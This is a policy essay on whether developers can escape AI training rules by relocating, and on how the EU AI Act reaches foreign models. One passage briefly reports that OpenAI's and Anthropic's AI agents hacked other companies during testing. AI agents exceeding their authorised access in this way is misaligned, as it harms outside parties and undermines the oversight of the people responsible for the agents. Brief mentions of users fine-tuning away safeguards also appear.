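Economists have studied this kind of escape for decades. They call a place that attracts dirty industry because its rules are lax a pollution haven. The early research that Vogel and Kagan reviewed found little sign that industry moved to such places. Much of it compared places at a single moment, which can hide the effect because regions with a lot of industry often have both dirty air and strict rules. Later studies followed plants, firms or industries over time and found more movement.

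The Clean Air Act regulated cars by where they were sold and factories by where they were located, and its factory rules provided one of the best tests of location-based regulation. Counties that failed to meet national air standards had to control polluting plants more strictly than counties that met them. In *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Industrial Activity*, Michael Greenstone (2002) compared the two groups using 1.75 million observations of individual plants. Between 1972 and 1987, the stricter counties lost about 590,000 jobs and $75 billion of output in polluting industries, relative to the others. The national loss may have been smaller, because some of the activity could have moved to counties with looser rules. The comparison counts any such move twice, as a loss to the first county and a gain to the second.

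Some production also went abroad. Rema Hanna's *US Environmental Regulation and FDI* (2010) followed American multinationals from 1966 to 1999 and compared firms that the Clean Air Act amendments affected to different degrees, allowing for trends in each industry. Regulation led the affected firms to increase their foreign assets by 5.3 percent and their foreign output by 9 percent. The heavily regulated firms did not favor developing countries, which they might have done if they had simply been looking for the weakest rules.

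Arik Levinson and Scott Taylor (2008), in *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect*, studied 130 American manufacturing industries and their trade with Canada and Mexico from 1977 to 1986. Net imports rose most in the industries where the cost of controlling pollution rose most. For the 20 hardest-hit industries, they attributed more than half of the growth in trade to regulation.

These effects are real but much smaller than a general exodus. *Footloose and Pollution-Free*, by Josh Ederington, Levinson and Jenny Minier (2005), offers an explanation. It found that the industries with the highest pollution costs were also the least footloose, or least able to move easily. An industry may be footloose, for instance, because its goods are cheap to ship and it has little money tied up in plant. A cement maker may pay heavily to clean up its kilns, but its plant is expensive and its product is too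 heavy to send far. An industry with mobile equipment and light products can move in response to a much smaller cost.

A trained model costs almost nothing to ship, so by that measure frontier training is easier to move than any factory. But the data centers it needs are among the most expensive facilities that private companies have ever built. Developers could rent data centers abroad, but someone would still have to own suitable ones there.

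### The warnings about California

AI companies and their allies have often warned that regulation would drive developers away. The best-known dispute was over SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety plans and be able to shut a model down. That August, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, that it could lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. Wiener replied that the bill covered companies doing business in California wherever they had their headquarters, so leaving would not exempt them. He added that the industry had made the same prediction about the state's privacy law, and it had not come true.

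Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, so no one learned which developers would have left California because of it. A year later he signed a lighter law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It took effect in January 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic kept their headquarters in San Francisco.

This is only weak evidence against the earlier warnings. SB 53 requires much less than SB 1047 would have, and a company has no reason to move to avoid a law that costs it little. Wiener's reply is another reason not to read too much into the companies' decision to stay, because a developer that cannot escape a law by moving may stay however much it dislikes the law. The outcome is therefore little evidence of what developers would do under a strict rule that applied only to training inside the state. Such a rule would have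 covered little frontier training anyway, as none of the five largest data centers is in California.

In a similar case, the Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California if state officials blocked their plans for the company's corporate structure. OpenAI said it had no plans to leave, and it stayed after reaching an agreement with the state.

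A warning of this kind costs a company almost nothing, and even a company that intends to stay may benefit from making one, because legislators who cannot tell whether it is serious may soften the bill. A long lease on a foreign cluster, or an order for chips to fill it, would be better evidence that the company plans to move, because such commitments are expensive and hard to reverse. Even these can mislead, since a company that needs more computing power every year has good commercial reasons to build abroad even without a mandate.

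### Austria's invitation to Anthropic

In June 2026 Austria openly tried to attract a frontier developer to Europe. Its state secretary for digitalization, Alexander Pröll, wrote to the European Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, asking the EU to explore bringing Anthropic there. The letter followed a US order that Anthropic cut off foreigners' access to its two most advanced models (Stanciuc, 2026, *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe*). The order might have given Anthropic a reason to look elsewhere, but it restricted access to models rather than imposing a safety mandate on training.

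According to Reuters' *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access* (2026), Pröll offered Anthropic legal certainty, market access, capital and compatible values. Pröll's "strategic establishment and participation" could have meant anything from a larger European office to public investment or a new headquarters. Pröll did not explain how it would happen and admitted that people would doubt whether it could. Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters.

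The German-language press was skeptical too. *Österreich will Anthropic in die EU locken* (2026) rated the chances of a move as slim. The pressure also eased quickly. Knudsen (2026) reports in *USA åpner opp for Anthropic igjen* that the United States was opening up to Anthropic again by July 1. The company had not moved its headquarters to Europe by December.

Austria offered Anthropic much of what it would need to move its legal seat, but very little of what it would need to train a model. The European Union had less than a twentieth of the world's AI computing power, and the large cluster that Amazon had built for Anthropic would have stayed in Indiana. Capital could eventually have paid for a new cluster in Europe, but it would not have been ready before the dispute that prompted the offer was over.

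### How quickly could training leave?

The best argument that training is easy to move is that its output is digital. *AI regulation*, by Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, argues that companies find it much cheaper to evade rules on digital services than on bulky goods, because a government can seize a car at the border. The paper's closest precedent for AI is Google Books. Google scanned the books in the United States, where it could defend the copying as fair use and European copyright law did not apply, and then offered the service to Europeans. A developer could likewise train a model in one country and offer it in another.

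The cost of the equipment may matter less over time than it appears to, because a developer with a site like Colossus 2 can finish its current runs there, keep the site for serving customers and build its next training cluster in another country. Frontier developers face this choice every year or two, when they need a new cluster. Governments are also competing to host data centers. India offers operators a twenty-year tax holiday, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues value at more than half a billion dollars for an eligible 100-megawatt site. A year's delay would cost about as much.

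Developers may go abroad even if no legislature regulates training. Several American states have considered bans on new data centers, and IFP, a think tank, argues that limited electricity supplies could push most new AI capacity out of the United States. Every foreign cluster built for such reasons would make it cheaper to move training later to avoid a site-based rule.

Frontier training may be hard to move because few countries have enough power to host it. Epoch AI expected American AI data centers to need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 5 percent of average American generating capacity, but about half of France's and 90 percent of the United Kingdom's. One developer would need only a fraction of that, so France could supply a single giant site, but it could not easily host the whole American industry. Developers might one day spread a training run over many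 smaller sites in different countries, but Epoch AI expected most to keep each run at one site for the next two years, because single data centers were growing fast enough to hold the largest runs.

Lancieri and colleagues also find that evasion is fairly rare, even among digital companies. One reason is that governments can respond by extending their laws abroad. In the 2010s an American appeals court ruled that Microsoft did not have to give emails stored in Europe to the FBI. Congress then passed the CLOUD Act of 2018, which requires American companies to hand over data under a warrant even if they store it abroad.

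A developer that needed to build a new foreign site would give a government plenty of time to respond. Construction would take thousands of workers two years or more and would be visible by satellite, so a legislature could change the legal basis on which the rule applies before the first training run began. A developer that already has enough chips abroad is a greater concern, because it could move its next run before the legislature had finished debating the first version of the rule.

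## Can a rule on sale or use bind a model trained in another country?

Under the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, applies to any provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. A provider is a company or other body that develops a model, or has one developed for it, and markets it under its own name. Because the act applies based on where a model is marketed, moving a training run from Texas to Abu Dhabi does not exempt a developer from it.

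A developer places a model on the market when it first supplies the model in the EU as part of a commercial activity, even for free. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) list ways of doing this, such as offering a chatbot or mobile app, publishing the weights for download, or copying the model onto a customer's own machines. The developer can also provide an application programming interface (API), which lets customers' software send requests to a model on the developer's servers. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means. But the Commission enforces the rules on these models through its AI Office and bases that enforcement on the guidelines.

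A provider from outside the EU must usually appoint an authorized representative inside it before placing a model on the market. The representative keeps the model's documentation and deals with the AI Office. A representative that has reason to believe the provider is breaking the rules must resign and tell the AI Office why, according to *Article 54 authorised representatives of providers of general purpose AI models*. This gives the AI Office someone in the EU to question, although any fine falls on the provider.

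### Duties that reach back into training

Sale triggers the EU AI Act, but many of the Act's duties concern training. *Article 53*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires every provider to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and to publish a summary of the content used to train the model. Most providers must also document how they trained and tested the model.

Providers of the most capable models, which the act calls models with systemic risk, must also evaluate these models, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure from attack. The act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A provider can contest this presumption, and the Commission can add models below the threshold.

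The threshold has a weakness that doesn't depend on where a model is trained. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that a developer can get more out of a model by using more computing power on each answer. An ability that would otherwise take 10^26 operations of training might then need only 10^24, which is well under the threshold.

The Commission treats a model's life as starting with its large pre-training run, and expects the provider to assess risks continuously from then on. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. Because developers allocate their chips in advance, the guidelines tell them to estimate the total compute before the run begins. A developer in Abu Dhabi that plans to sell in Europe may therefore have to notify the Commission before it starts training, though it does not need permission to start. However,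 the act exempts research and development done before a model reaches the market, which leaves some doubt about how firmly these duties bind during the run.

### One model, four routes

Suppose an American developer trains a model in Abu Dhabi with 3 × 10^26 operations, thirty times the threshold. Whether the act's rules on models apply depends on what the developer does with it next.

| What the developer does | Do the rules on models apply? | Who is the provider? |
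|---|---|---|
| Sells access to EU users through an API | Yes | The developer |
| Supplies it to a firm that builds it into a product sold in the EU | Yes | The developer, unless it supplied the model outside the EU and clearly ruled out use there; then the other firm |
| Publishes the weights for download in the EU | Yes | The developer |
| Closes it to EU users | No, unless another firm brings the model in | Nobody, or that other firm |

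API access is the simplest case. Even if a German company sends its requests to servers in Virginia, the developer is supplying the model in the EU and owes every duty described above.

Products are a harder case because the developer may never deal with anyone in Europe. A Canadian software company could build an American developer's model into an accounting program and sell the program in France. The guidelines treat the model as on the EU market once the program is sold there, and hold the American developer responsible for the model. The developer can avoid this by excluding distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way". If the Canadian company still sells the program in France, it becomes the model's provider and has to document a training run that it did not carry out. It could hardly do that without the developer's records, so in practice the exclusion may keep the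 model out of the French product.

If the developer publishes the weights on a public repository, it is the provider even if another company runs the site. The act exempts open-source models from the technical documentation and the authorized representative, provided that anyone may use, change and redistribute them for free. But the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so this developer would owe all the duties. A European company that trained the model further would become the provider of the new version if it used more than about a third of the original computation, or 10^26 operations in this case. According to the guidelines, few companies currently do that much further training.

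In the last case, the developer has no duties under the act's rules on models, because it refuses European customers and forbids its other customers to pass the model on to Europe. The act separately covers foreign companies if people in the EU use the output of their AI systems. For example, it could apply to a company in Singapore that used the model to screen job applicants for an employer in Berlin. But that clause concerns the finished system and would not impose the training duties on the American developer.

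### What the Commission can do

The duties on providers began to apply on August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on August 2, 2026, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate models, and order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. It can also fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

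Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can ask for a model's weights, its source code and access to the infrastructure that hosts it when evaluating the model, up to everything the provider's own employees can see. It can also make the provider switch off any logging that would show what the evaluators did. If the risk is urgent and there appears to be a violation, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. It normally has five years from the violation to impose a fine, and must first give the provider at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings.

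The power to exclude a model probably matters more than the fine. In the invented example near the start, a developer earned 100 a year, 20 of it in the regulated country, and complying cost 5. If the 100 is its turnover, the largest fine is 3. A developer that expected only one fine would save money by breaking the rule, but losing the market would cost it 20.

A further change in July 2026 gave the AI Office sole responsibility for overseeing products whose maker also made the underlying model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. This simplified enforcement because these companies no longer deal with separate national authorities.

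The first test of these powers concerns two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. Both disclosed that their AI agents had hacked other companies during testing, and the Commission asked them for explanations, as Euronews reported in October in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Lawyers disagree about whether the act covers the incidents, partly because of its exemption for research, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. On December 6 the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies and could open formal investigations that month, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

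### Testing a model and checking how it was made

American officials could test a Honda's exhaust without visiting the factory in Japan, but some training practices leave no trace in the finished model. For example, the Commission cannot tell from testing a model whether its developer assessed the risks halfway through training.

Even deciding whether a model exceeds the threshold of 10^25 operations depends partly on the developer's word. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations in a training run as *C* = 6*ND*, where *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens (pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 200 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which is over the threshold. If the developer reported only 8 trillion tokens, the estimate would be 9.6 × 10^24, just under it.

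An evaluator who has the model can count its weights but not the tokens it was trained on. To check the token count, the evaluator would need the developer's logs or the data center's records of how many chips ran and for how long. The guidelines accept estimates within 30 percent. Errors of that size don't matter for the largest models, which are far above the threshold, but a rule about how a developer conducts training would depend on the same kinds of records.

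Authors have an even harder time checking what a developer did. Kochetkov (2026), in *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI*, notes that they have no independent way to inspect a model's training data. Their only routine source of information is the developer's own published summary.

Governments sometimes inspect production abroad. American law treats a drug as adulterated, and so unfit for sale, if the factory that made it refuses an inspection by the Food and Drug Administration. A factory in India can turn inspectors away, but it then loses its American customers. The AI Act is similar in one respect, because the Commission can fine a provider that refuses access to a model or supplies misleading information.

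But training is harder to inspect than drug production. A drug factory makes the same product repeatedly, so an inspector who arrives late can still watch the process. A developer trains a particular model once, and by the time the Commission inquires, the chips may be running something else. Inspectors would have to be on site during the run or rely on records made at the time. The implementing regulation mentions access to the infrastructure that hosts a model, but not to the cluster that trained it. If that cluster is in Abu Dhabi, European officials would also need the consent of its owner, and presumably of the Emirati government.

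A violation discovered after training can be expensive to correct, since the developer might have to train the model again. The Commission allowed for this when the rules began to apply, by not requiring providers of models already on the market to retrain them, or remove learned material from them, if that is impossible or disproportionately burdensome. Regulators might be just as reluctant to ban a popular new model over a fault in its training, particularly if the model itself passed every test.

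### The shrimp dispute

A government that sets conditions on how foreigners make a product may also have to defend them under trade law. The leading case, US–Shrimp, concerned sea turtles that drown in shrimp nets. American shrimp boats had to use nets with a turtle excluder device, a grid that guides turtles out through an opening. In 1989 Congress banned imports of shrimp caught in ways that harmed turtles, unless the exporting country had comparable protections. Like the steel bar from the dirty furnace, a frozen shrimp looks the same however it was produced. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand challenged the ban at the World Trade Organization (WTO).

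In the early 1990s, two trade panels rejected American bans on tuna caught in ways that killed dolphins, although governments never formally adopted either ruling. In October 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body was more permissive, holding that a country may, in principle, make access to its market depend on whether exporters follow a policy it has set. That case concerned an American ban on shrimp caught in ways that endangered sea turtles. The ban qualified under an exception for conserving natural resources, and the Appellate Body found a sufficient link to the United States because some of the waters the turtles migrate through are American.

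The United States still lost because of how it applied the ban. It required other countries to adopt essentially the same program as its own, and it turned away shrimp caught with the right device if they came from a country it had not certified. It negotiated seriously with countries in the Americas but not with the four that complained. It also gave Caribbean countries three years to adapt and the complainants four months. Countries it refused to certify got no hearing and no written reasons.

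The United States then agreed to accept other programs that protected turtles equally well, and offered talks and technical help. Malaysia challenged the ban again and lost in 2001, and the ban stayed in place.

A training mandate would be more likely to survive such a challenge if it accepted different methods that achieved the same level of safety, treated domestic and foreign developers alike, and gave them time to adapt and a fair hearing. The AI Act does much of this. It imposes the same duties on European and foreign providers, and it lets providers that do not follow the Commission's code of practice show compliance in other ways.

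The shrimp case is an imperfect precedent, because shrimp are goods and access to a model through an API is more likely to count as a service. The WTO's agreement on services has exceptions for public order and human life and health, among others, but not for natural resources. WTO rulings are also harder to enforce than they were in 1998, because the Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 and a government that loses a case can often block the ruling by appealing. The EU may have more to fear from political retaliation, which helped to defeat its emissions charge on foreign flights.

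### Parliament's copyright proposal

The European Parliament has called for a production rule of this kind for AI training. On March 10, 2026, it voted 460 to 71, with 88 abstentions, for a resolution on AI and copyright, according to its *Protecting copyrighted work and the EU’s creative sector*. The AI Act already requires a copyright policy. The resolution, *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), would also apply EU copyright law to the training of any generative model on the EU market, wherever that training took place, and bar models whose developers had not complied with that law.

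EU law lets companies copy works for data mining if they have lawful access to them and the owners have not opted out. American law has no such opt-out, and a developer that trains in Virginia can argue that its copying is fair use. Under Parliament's rule, that developer could lose access to the European market even if an American court accepted its argument.

To get around the lack of evidence, Parliament also proposed that developers list every protected work they had used. If a developer's disclosures fell short, courts would presume that it had used the works in question unless it proved otherwise. A developer that had lost or hidden its records would then be worse off than one that had kept them. A safety mandate could include a similar presumption that a developer had skipped any required test for which it had no record.

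But a presumption is fair only if developers can realistically keep the records. Copyright arises without registration, so a company that trains on much of the public internet may be unable to identify every protected work. Nearly every developer might then fail the disclosure test. Keeping a log of a few dozen safety tests would be much easier.

The resolution has no legal force. The Commission will decide whether to propose a law (Mazzantini, 2026). The proposal might also be harder to defend under trade law than a safety mandate. Parliament wants European authors to be paid fairly and foreign companies not to gain an unfair advantage. Preventing a model from helping someone make a weapon fits the exception for life and health better than either of those aims.

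### Copies and companies out of reach

A developer that serves a model through an API can change it or shut it down for every customer at once, but it cannot do the same to copies that other people run. A business that pays to run the model on its own computers is still a customer, and the act covers the developer that supplied it. But if the Commission orders a developer to withdraw an open-weight model, the developer can only remove the official download. Other websites may keep offering the file, and anyone who already has it can keep using it.

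Technical controls have the same limitation. Ansari assessed twenty ways to govern models in use, such as monitoring requests, and found that the basic technology for fifteen of them was already in commercial production. But those ratings apply to models that large commercial providers run. Many of the controls become ineffective when people run the weights themselves, and users can train a model further to remove its built-in safeguards. The EU can still regulate businesses in Europe that use these copies, but the act places no duties on individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes.

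The Commission also has little leverage over a provider with no business in Europe. Suppose a foreign laboratory publishes its weights for free and has no European office, customers or bank account. If the release is part of a commercial activity, the laboratory is a provider under the act and the Commission can fine it. But the Commission would have trouble collecting the fine, because courts outside the EU generally do not enforce another government's penalties. Exclusion from the EU market would not cost the laboratory any income either (*R* is zero in the earlier model), so complying with even a cheap mandate would cost it more than being excluded. It might still comply if it hoped to find paying customers in Europe later.

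A developer that sells only outside the EU does not break the law, even if a criminal abroad uses its model to hack a hospital in Lyon.

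## Do developers comply everywhere, make a separate version or withdraw?

Most leading developers want to sell in Europe. They can build every model to the European standard, make a separate version for Europe, or stay out of that market.

### The 2022 forecast

In August 2022, when the act was still a draft and ChatGPT had not come out, Siegmann and Anderljung expected large American technology companies to apply some of the European rules worldwide. They thought this most likely for certain products that the draft classed as high-risk, such as medical devices and software for hiring and managing workers. Their main reason was the cost of "early forking", or splitting a product into two versions early in development.

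If a rule requires different training data, a company that wants a less restricted product for other countries has to assemble two datasets, train two models and maintain both. This duplication is especially wasteful for a general-purpose model, because the developer trains it once at great expense and then spreads the cost over many products and customers. Once the developer has paid for a compliant model, it can offer it everywhere at little extra cost.

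A separate version costs much less when it requires changes only late in development. After Europe revised its rules on driver assistance in 2018, Tesla cut back Autopilot there with a software update and left its cars elsewhere unchanged. Siegmann and Anderljung expected separate versions of AI products wherever a company could comply through similarly late changes, by fine-tuning a finished model, filtering its outputs or telling users they are talking to a machine. The company could usually decide which version to provide by checking a customer's internet address. They also expected separate versions in markets that were already regional, such as credit scoring. They thought worldwide compliance was less likely where its cost rises with the number of customers, as it does when people must oversee a system's decisions.

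Nobody can test the forecast about high-risk products yet, because the EU has postponed the duties to December 2027 for standalone systems and August 2028 for systems built into regulated products (송, 2026, *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담*). The rules on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, so the evidence so far comes mostly from those rules and from older European laws.

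### Who signed the code of practice

In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice that gives developers a ready-made way to comply with the rules on general-purpose models. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, though the safety and security chapter matters only to developers of the most capable models. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still obey the act. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines.

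Some 26 companies were among the first to sign the code, according to Kroet (2025). In September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Meta had refused to sign, and the leading Chinese developers were not on the list either.

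The signatures are good evidence that most of the leading American developers meant to stay in Europe. They are weaker evidence of a Brussels effect, because the code is a way to comply with European law, and signing it commits a company to nothing in other markets. Such a code can still spread, though, and Siegmann and Anderljung note that Google and Facebook applied the EU's code on illegal hate speech worldwide. Much of the safety chapter may also spread, since a developer that sells one model everywhere can hardly assess its risks for Europeans alone.

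The leading developers were publishing safety frameworks before the code. These set out how they will test for dangerous abilities and what they will do if they find them. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024, so the code cannot be the reason the frameworks exist. It may have influenced later editions, but California's SB 53 also requires published frameworks, so it is hard to attribute any particular change to the code.

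The summaries of training data that the act requires are a better test, because large developers had kept most of this information to themselves. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, by the Dublin research group AIAL, counted them in August 2026. AIAL complained that Google had covered whole families of models with a single document despite significant differences in how it trained them, whereas Anthropic and Mistral had published separate summaries for related models. Tech Policy Press argued that big developers were skirting the duty. People outside Europe can read the summaries too, so the rule has had some effect there, but vague summaries are of little use to anyone.

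### Products that reached Europe late

Euronews (2026) reported that developers had delayed or blocked 11 percent of advanced language model releases in Europe. The figure comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a report by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), where Anderljung was head of policy at the time of the 2022 forecast. GovAI's researchers listed 375 models that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released between June 2018 and May 2026, and checked whether each had reached the EU and the UK later than the United States, or not at all. The UK figure was 7 percent.

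The researchers then used public sources to judge the most likely cause of each delay. They counted 68 delays and non-releases, apparently counting the EU and the UK separately, and tentatively attributed 56 of them mainly to regulation. Nine had another main cause, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for a language. The main regulatory obstacle was data protection law, particularly its limits on training with personal data. The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything, though its rules on models applied for only the last ten months of the period and were not yet enforceable.

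Companies have reasons to blame a law they want to weaken. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, many European policymakers believed that companies were slowing their launches to make a political point, while the companies said they were being prudent. GovAI's comparison with the UK suggests that regulation mattered but its wording was only part of the problem. British and European data protection laws are broadly similar, and the researchers attribute the higher European rate to regulators enforcing the rules more aggressively and clarifying them more slowly.

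About 26 percent of Meta's releases were late or missing in the EU, the highest rate of the four companies. In 2024 Meta said that requests from Ireland's data protection regulator had hindered its plan to train on public Facebook and Instagram posts, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024). Some of the best-known delays involve finished products as well as models. TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* lists most of them.

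| Product | Rule blamed | When it reached the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Meta AI, a chatbot | Data protection law | 18 months after the United States |
| Google's AI Overviews, which summarize search results | EU regulation in general | Nine months after the United States, in eight member states at first |
| Apple Intelligence on the iPhone | Digital Markets Act | Spring 2025, after a delay |
| Meta's Llama 4 models | EU regulation in general | Not included in the April 2025 launch |
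| Apple's Siri AI on the iPhone and iPad | Digital Markets Act | Apple had no date in June 2026 |

Products that reached Europe late sometimes had fewer features there. Meta AI launched as a text-only assistant with fewer functions than in other markets, according to The Day After AI's *Meta AI Launches Across Europe with Text-Only Features for GDPR Compliance*. Other delays affected only some customers. Europeans waited 71 days to use Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, the highest-ranked model in the world at its release, on the web, but European software developers could use it through the API as soon as American ones.

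Apple's delay of Siri AI in the EU is the clearest recent case of a company withholding a product. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is a competition law that requires the largest technology platforms to open up to rivals. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), Apple said that under regulators' interpretation, the law would require it to give any company's assistant direct access to private data and control over other apps as soon as Siri AI launched in Europe. Apple proposed an intermediary program that would let rival assistants use the same features more safely. It offered to launch Siri AI in Europe at once and phase in the program over 18 months, but the European Commission refused.

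The Commission blamed Apple for not producing an adequate plan to let other assistants work with its devices, according to Techopedia's *European Union Delays Make Siri AI Ground Zero*. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, discussed the dispute with Henna Virkkunen on June 30 (Stanciuc (2026), *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks*), but Siri AI remained blocked on European iPhones. In August the Commission was still contesting Apple's account on a public question-and-answer page (Lefebvre (2026), *Siri AI en Europe*).

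Apple did plan to offer Siri AI to Europeans on Macs and Vision Pro headsets. It would have had less reason to do so if it simply wanted to punish Europe. The plan also shows how finely a company can divide a product, since the same person in Paris could have the assistant on a laptop but not on a phone.

This pattern matches part of the 2022 forecast. Siegmann and Anderljung doubted that much of the DMA would spread abroad, and suggested that the DMA and a companion law on online content might affect how big companies deployed AI in Europe more than the AI Act would. They also foresaw that developers might launch in other markets first. But data protection rules on training would require a separate European model to be split off early in development, which should favor a single compliant model, and several companies delayed their European launches instead. A delay spares a company the cost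 of a second model and gives it time to learn what the regulator will accept.

### Is the Brussels effect fading?

In *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?*, Charles Mok, a researcher at Stanford University, argues that the effect is weaker for AI than it was for online shopping and social media. Mok calls it passive because it relies on foreign companies wanting access to Europe, while the United States and China compete with subsidies and export controls. Many countries also want their own models, trained on their own languages, and critics in France and Germany call the AI Act too burdensome for start-ups. Mok does not think the European market has become less attractive, so the argument is more about whether other governments will copy the act than about whether OpenAI will make a separate model for Europe.

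The American government has also turned against such rules. When the code of practice came out, the administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign it. In August 2025 President Trump threatened new tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI openly favored licensing powerful models in 2023, but that the federal government has since opposed even state laws on frontier AI. A company that resists a European rule can now hope that Washington will help fight it, as foreign governments fought the EU's charge on airlines' emissions.

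The EU's own delay is also evidence against the effect, but only for high-risk systems. The Commission received its powers over general-purpose models on schedule in August 2026, despite the American criticism. Early that year, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft joined a task force on applying the code (Bertuzzi 2026, *AI model developers see EU launch task force*). By the end of July, about 190 organizations had signed a separate European code on labeling AI-generated content (CADE, *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*). GovAI found that delays had generally become rarer over the years, and that none of the four companies it studied delayed or withheld a publicly released model in the EU between January and May 2026.

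Figueiredo (2026) notes in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI* that GovAI's data end before enforcement began, and that the researchers warned enforcement could create new barriers. The researchers also suggest explanations for the fall in delays that have little to do with the act: the companies had built up their legal departments, and regulators had clarified how data protection law applied to language models.

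Some of what looks like European influence may be companies and governments independently reaching similar conclusions. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to examine frontier models. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, pointed out that Europe had already enacted much of the law Amodei wanted, though he did not mention it. The act may have become a model for others, or people worried about the same risks may just tend to propose the same remedies.

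The evidence that European rules change what companies do in Europe is much better than the evidence that they change what companies do elsewhere. The signatures, the delays and the text-only chatbot all concern access to the European market. Showing a de facto Brussels effect would require finding a developer that trained or tested a model differently for everyone because European law required it. The act has been enforceable for too short a time to expect many clear examples.

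### Which duties can a developer confine to Europe?

Whether a mandate protects people outside the regulated market depends heavily on the stage at which its duties apply. A developer can turn on an output filter for users in France and leave it off for users in Peru, but if it has only one copy of the weights, securing that copy against theft protects people in both countries.

| Duty | When the developer carries it out | Can the developer confine it to one market? |
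|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework or data summary | At any time | No, because anyone can read it |
| Exclude certain material from the training data | Before training | Only by training a second model |
| Test for dangerous abilities during the run | During training | Only by training a second model |
| Guard the weights against theft | During and after training | No, unless each market has its own model |
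| Make the model refuse certain requests | Usually after the main training run | Yes, with a second fine-tuned version |
| Filter outputs or show a notice | Whenever someone uses the model | Yes, cheaply |

A mandate on frontier training would mostly consist of duties that are hard to confine to one market. If a developer has to pause a run at set points to test the model, it cannot do this after training is finished. It could train a second model without the pauses for the rest of the world, but it would then have to pay for two frontier training runs. Unless the tests caused a long delay, a single compliant run would be cheaper, and users everywhere would get a model that had passed the tests.

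The developer could still undo some of the benefit afterwards. If the tests show that a model will help with a weapon, the developer could train it to refuse but apply that training only to the European version. It would be harder to limit the benefit to Europe if the mandate required the developer to fix the underlying problem before the run continued, or to keep the dangerous material out of the training data.

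Regulators sometimes accept changes to a service as a remedy for a problem in training. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority restricted ChatGPT, partly because it found that OpenAI had no adequate legal basis for using personal data in training. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) recounts that the order applied to the service in Italy, although the disputed data had already influenced the model's weights. OpenAI restored the service after adding information for users and ways for them to exercise their rights. It could have made these changes for Italy alone. It did not publicly clarify whether it had removed the personal data.

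Users can also get around geographic blocks with a VPN, which disguises their location. In January 2025, when OpenAI's video generator Sora was not yet available in the EU or the UK, Fortune (2025) reported that guides were spreading online that showed Europeans how to reach such tools this way. Siegmann and Anderljung expected regulators to be satisfied with a good-faith effort to identify European customers. If regulators demanded more certainty, separate versions would become more expensive.

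### What is the European market worth?

In the worked example, a developer complies as long as the cheapest way to comply costs less than the income it would lose by leaving. Public revenue figures for real developers are mostly worldwide totals. Anthropic had revenue of $16.956 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, which cites the company's filing for its stock market listing. OpenAI had $5.7 billion in the first quarter, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1*. Neither total shows how much came from the EU, so the table below uses assumed EU shares. It also multiplies each quarter's revenue by four to estimate annual revenue.

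| Assumed EU share of revenue | Anthropic, per year | OpenAI, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | $3.4 billion | $1.1 billion |
| 10 percent | $6.8 billion | $2.3 billion |
| 20 percent | $13.6 billion | $4.6 billion |

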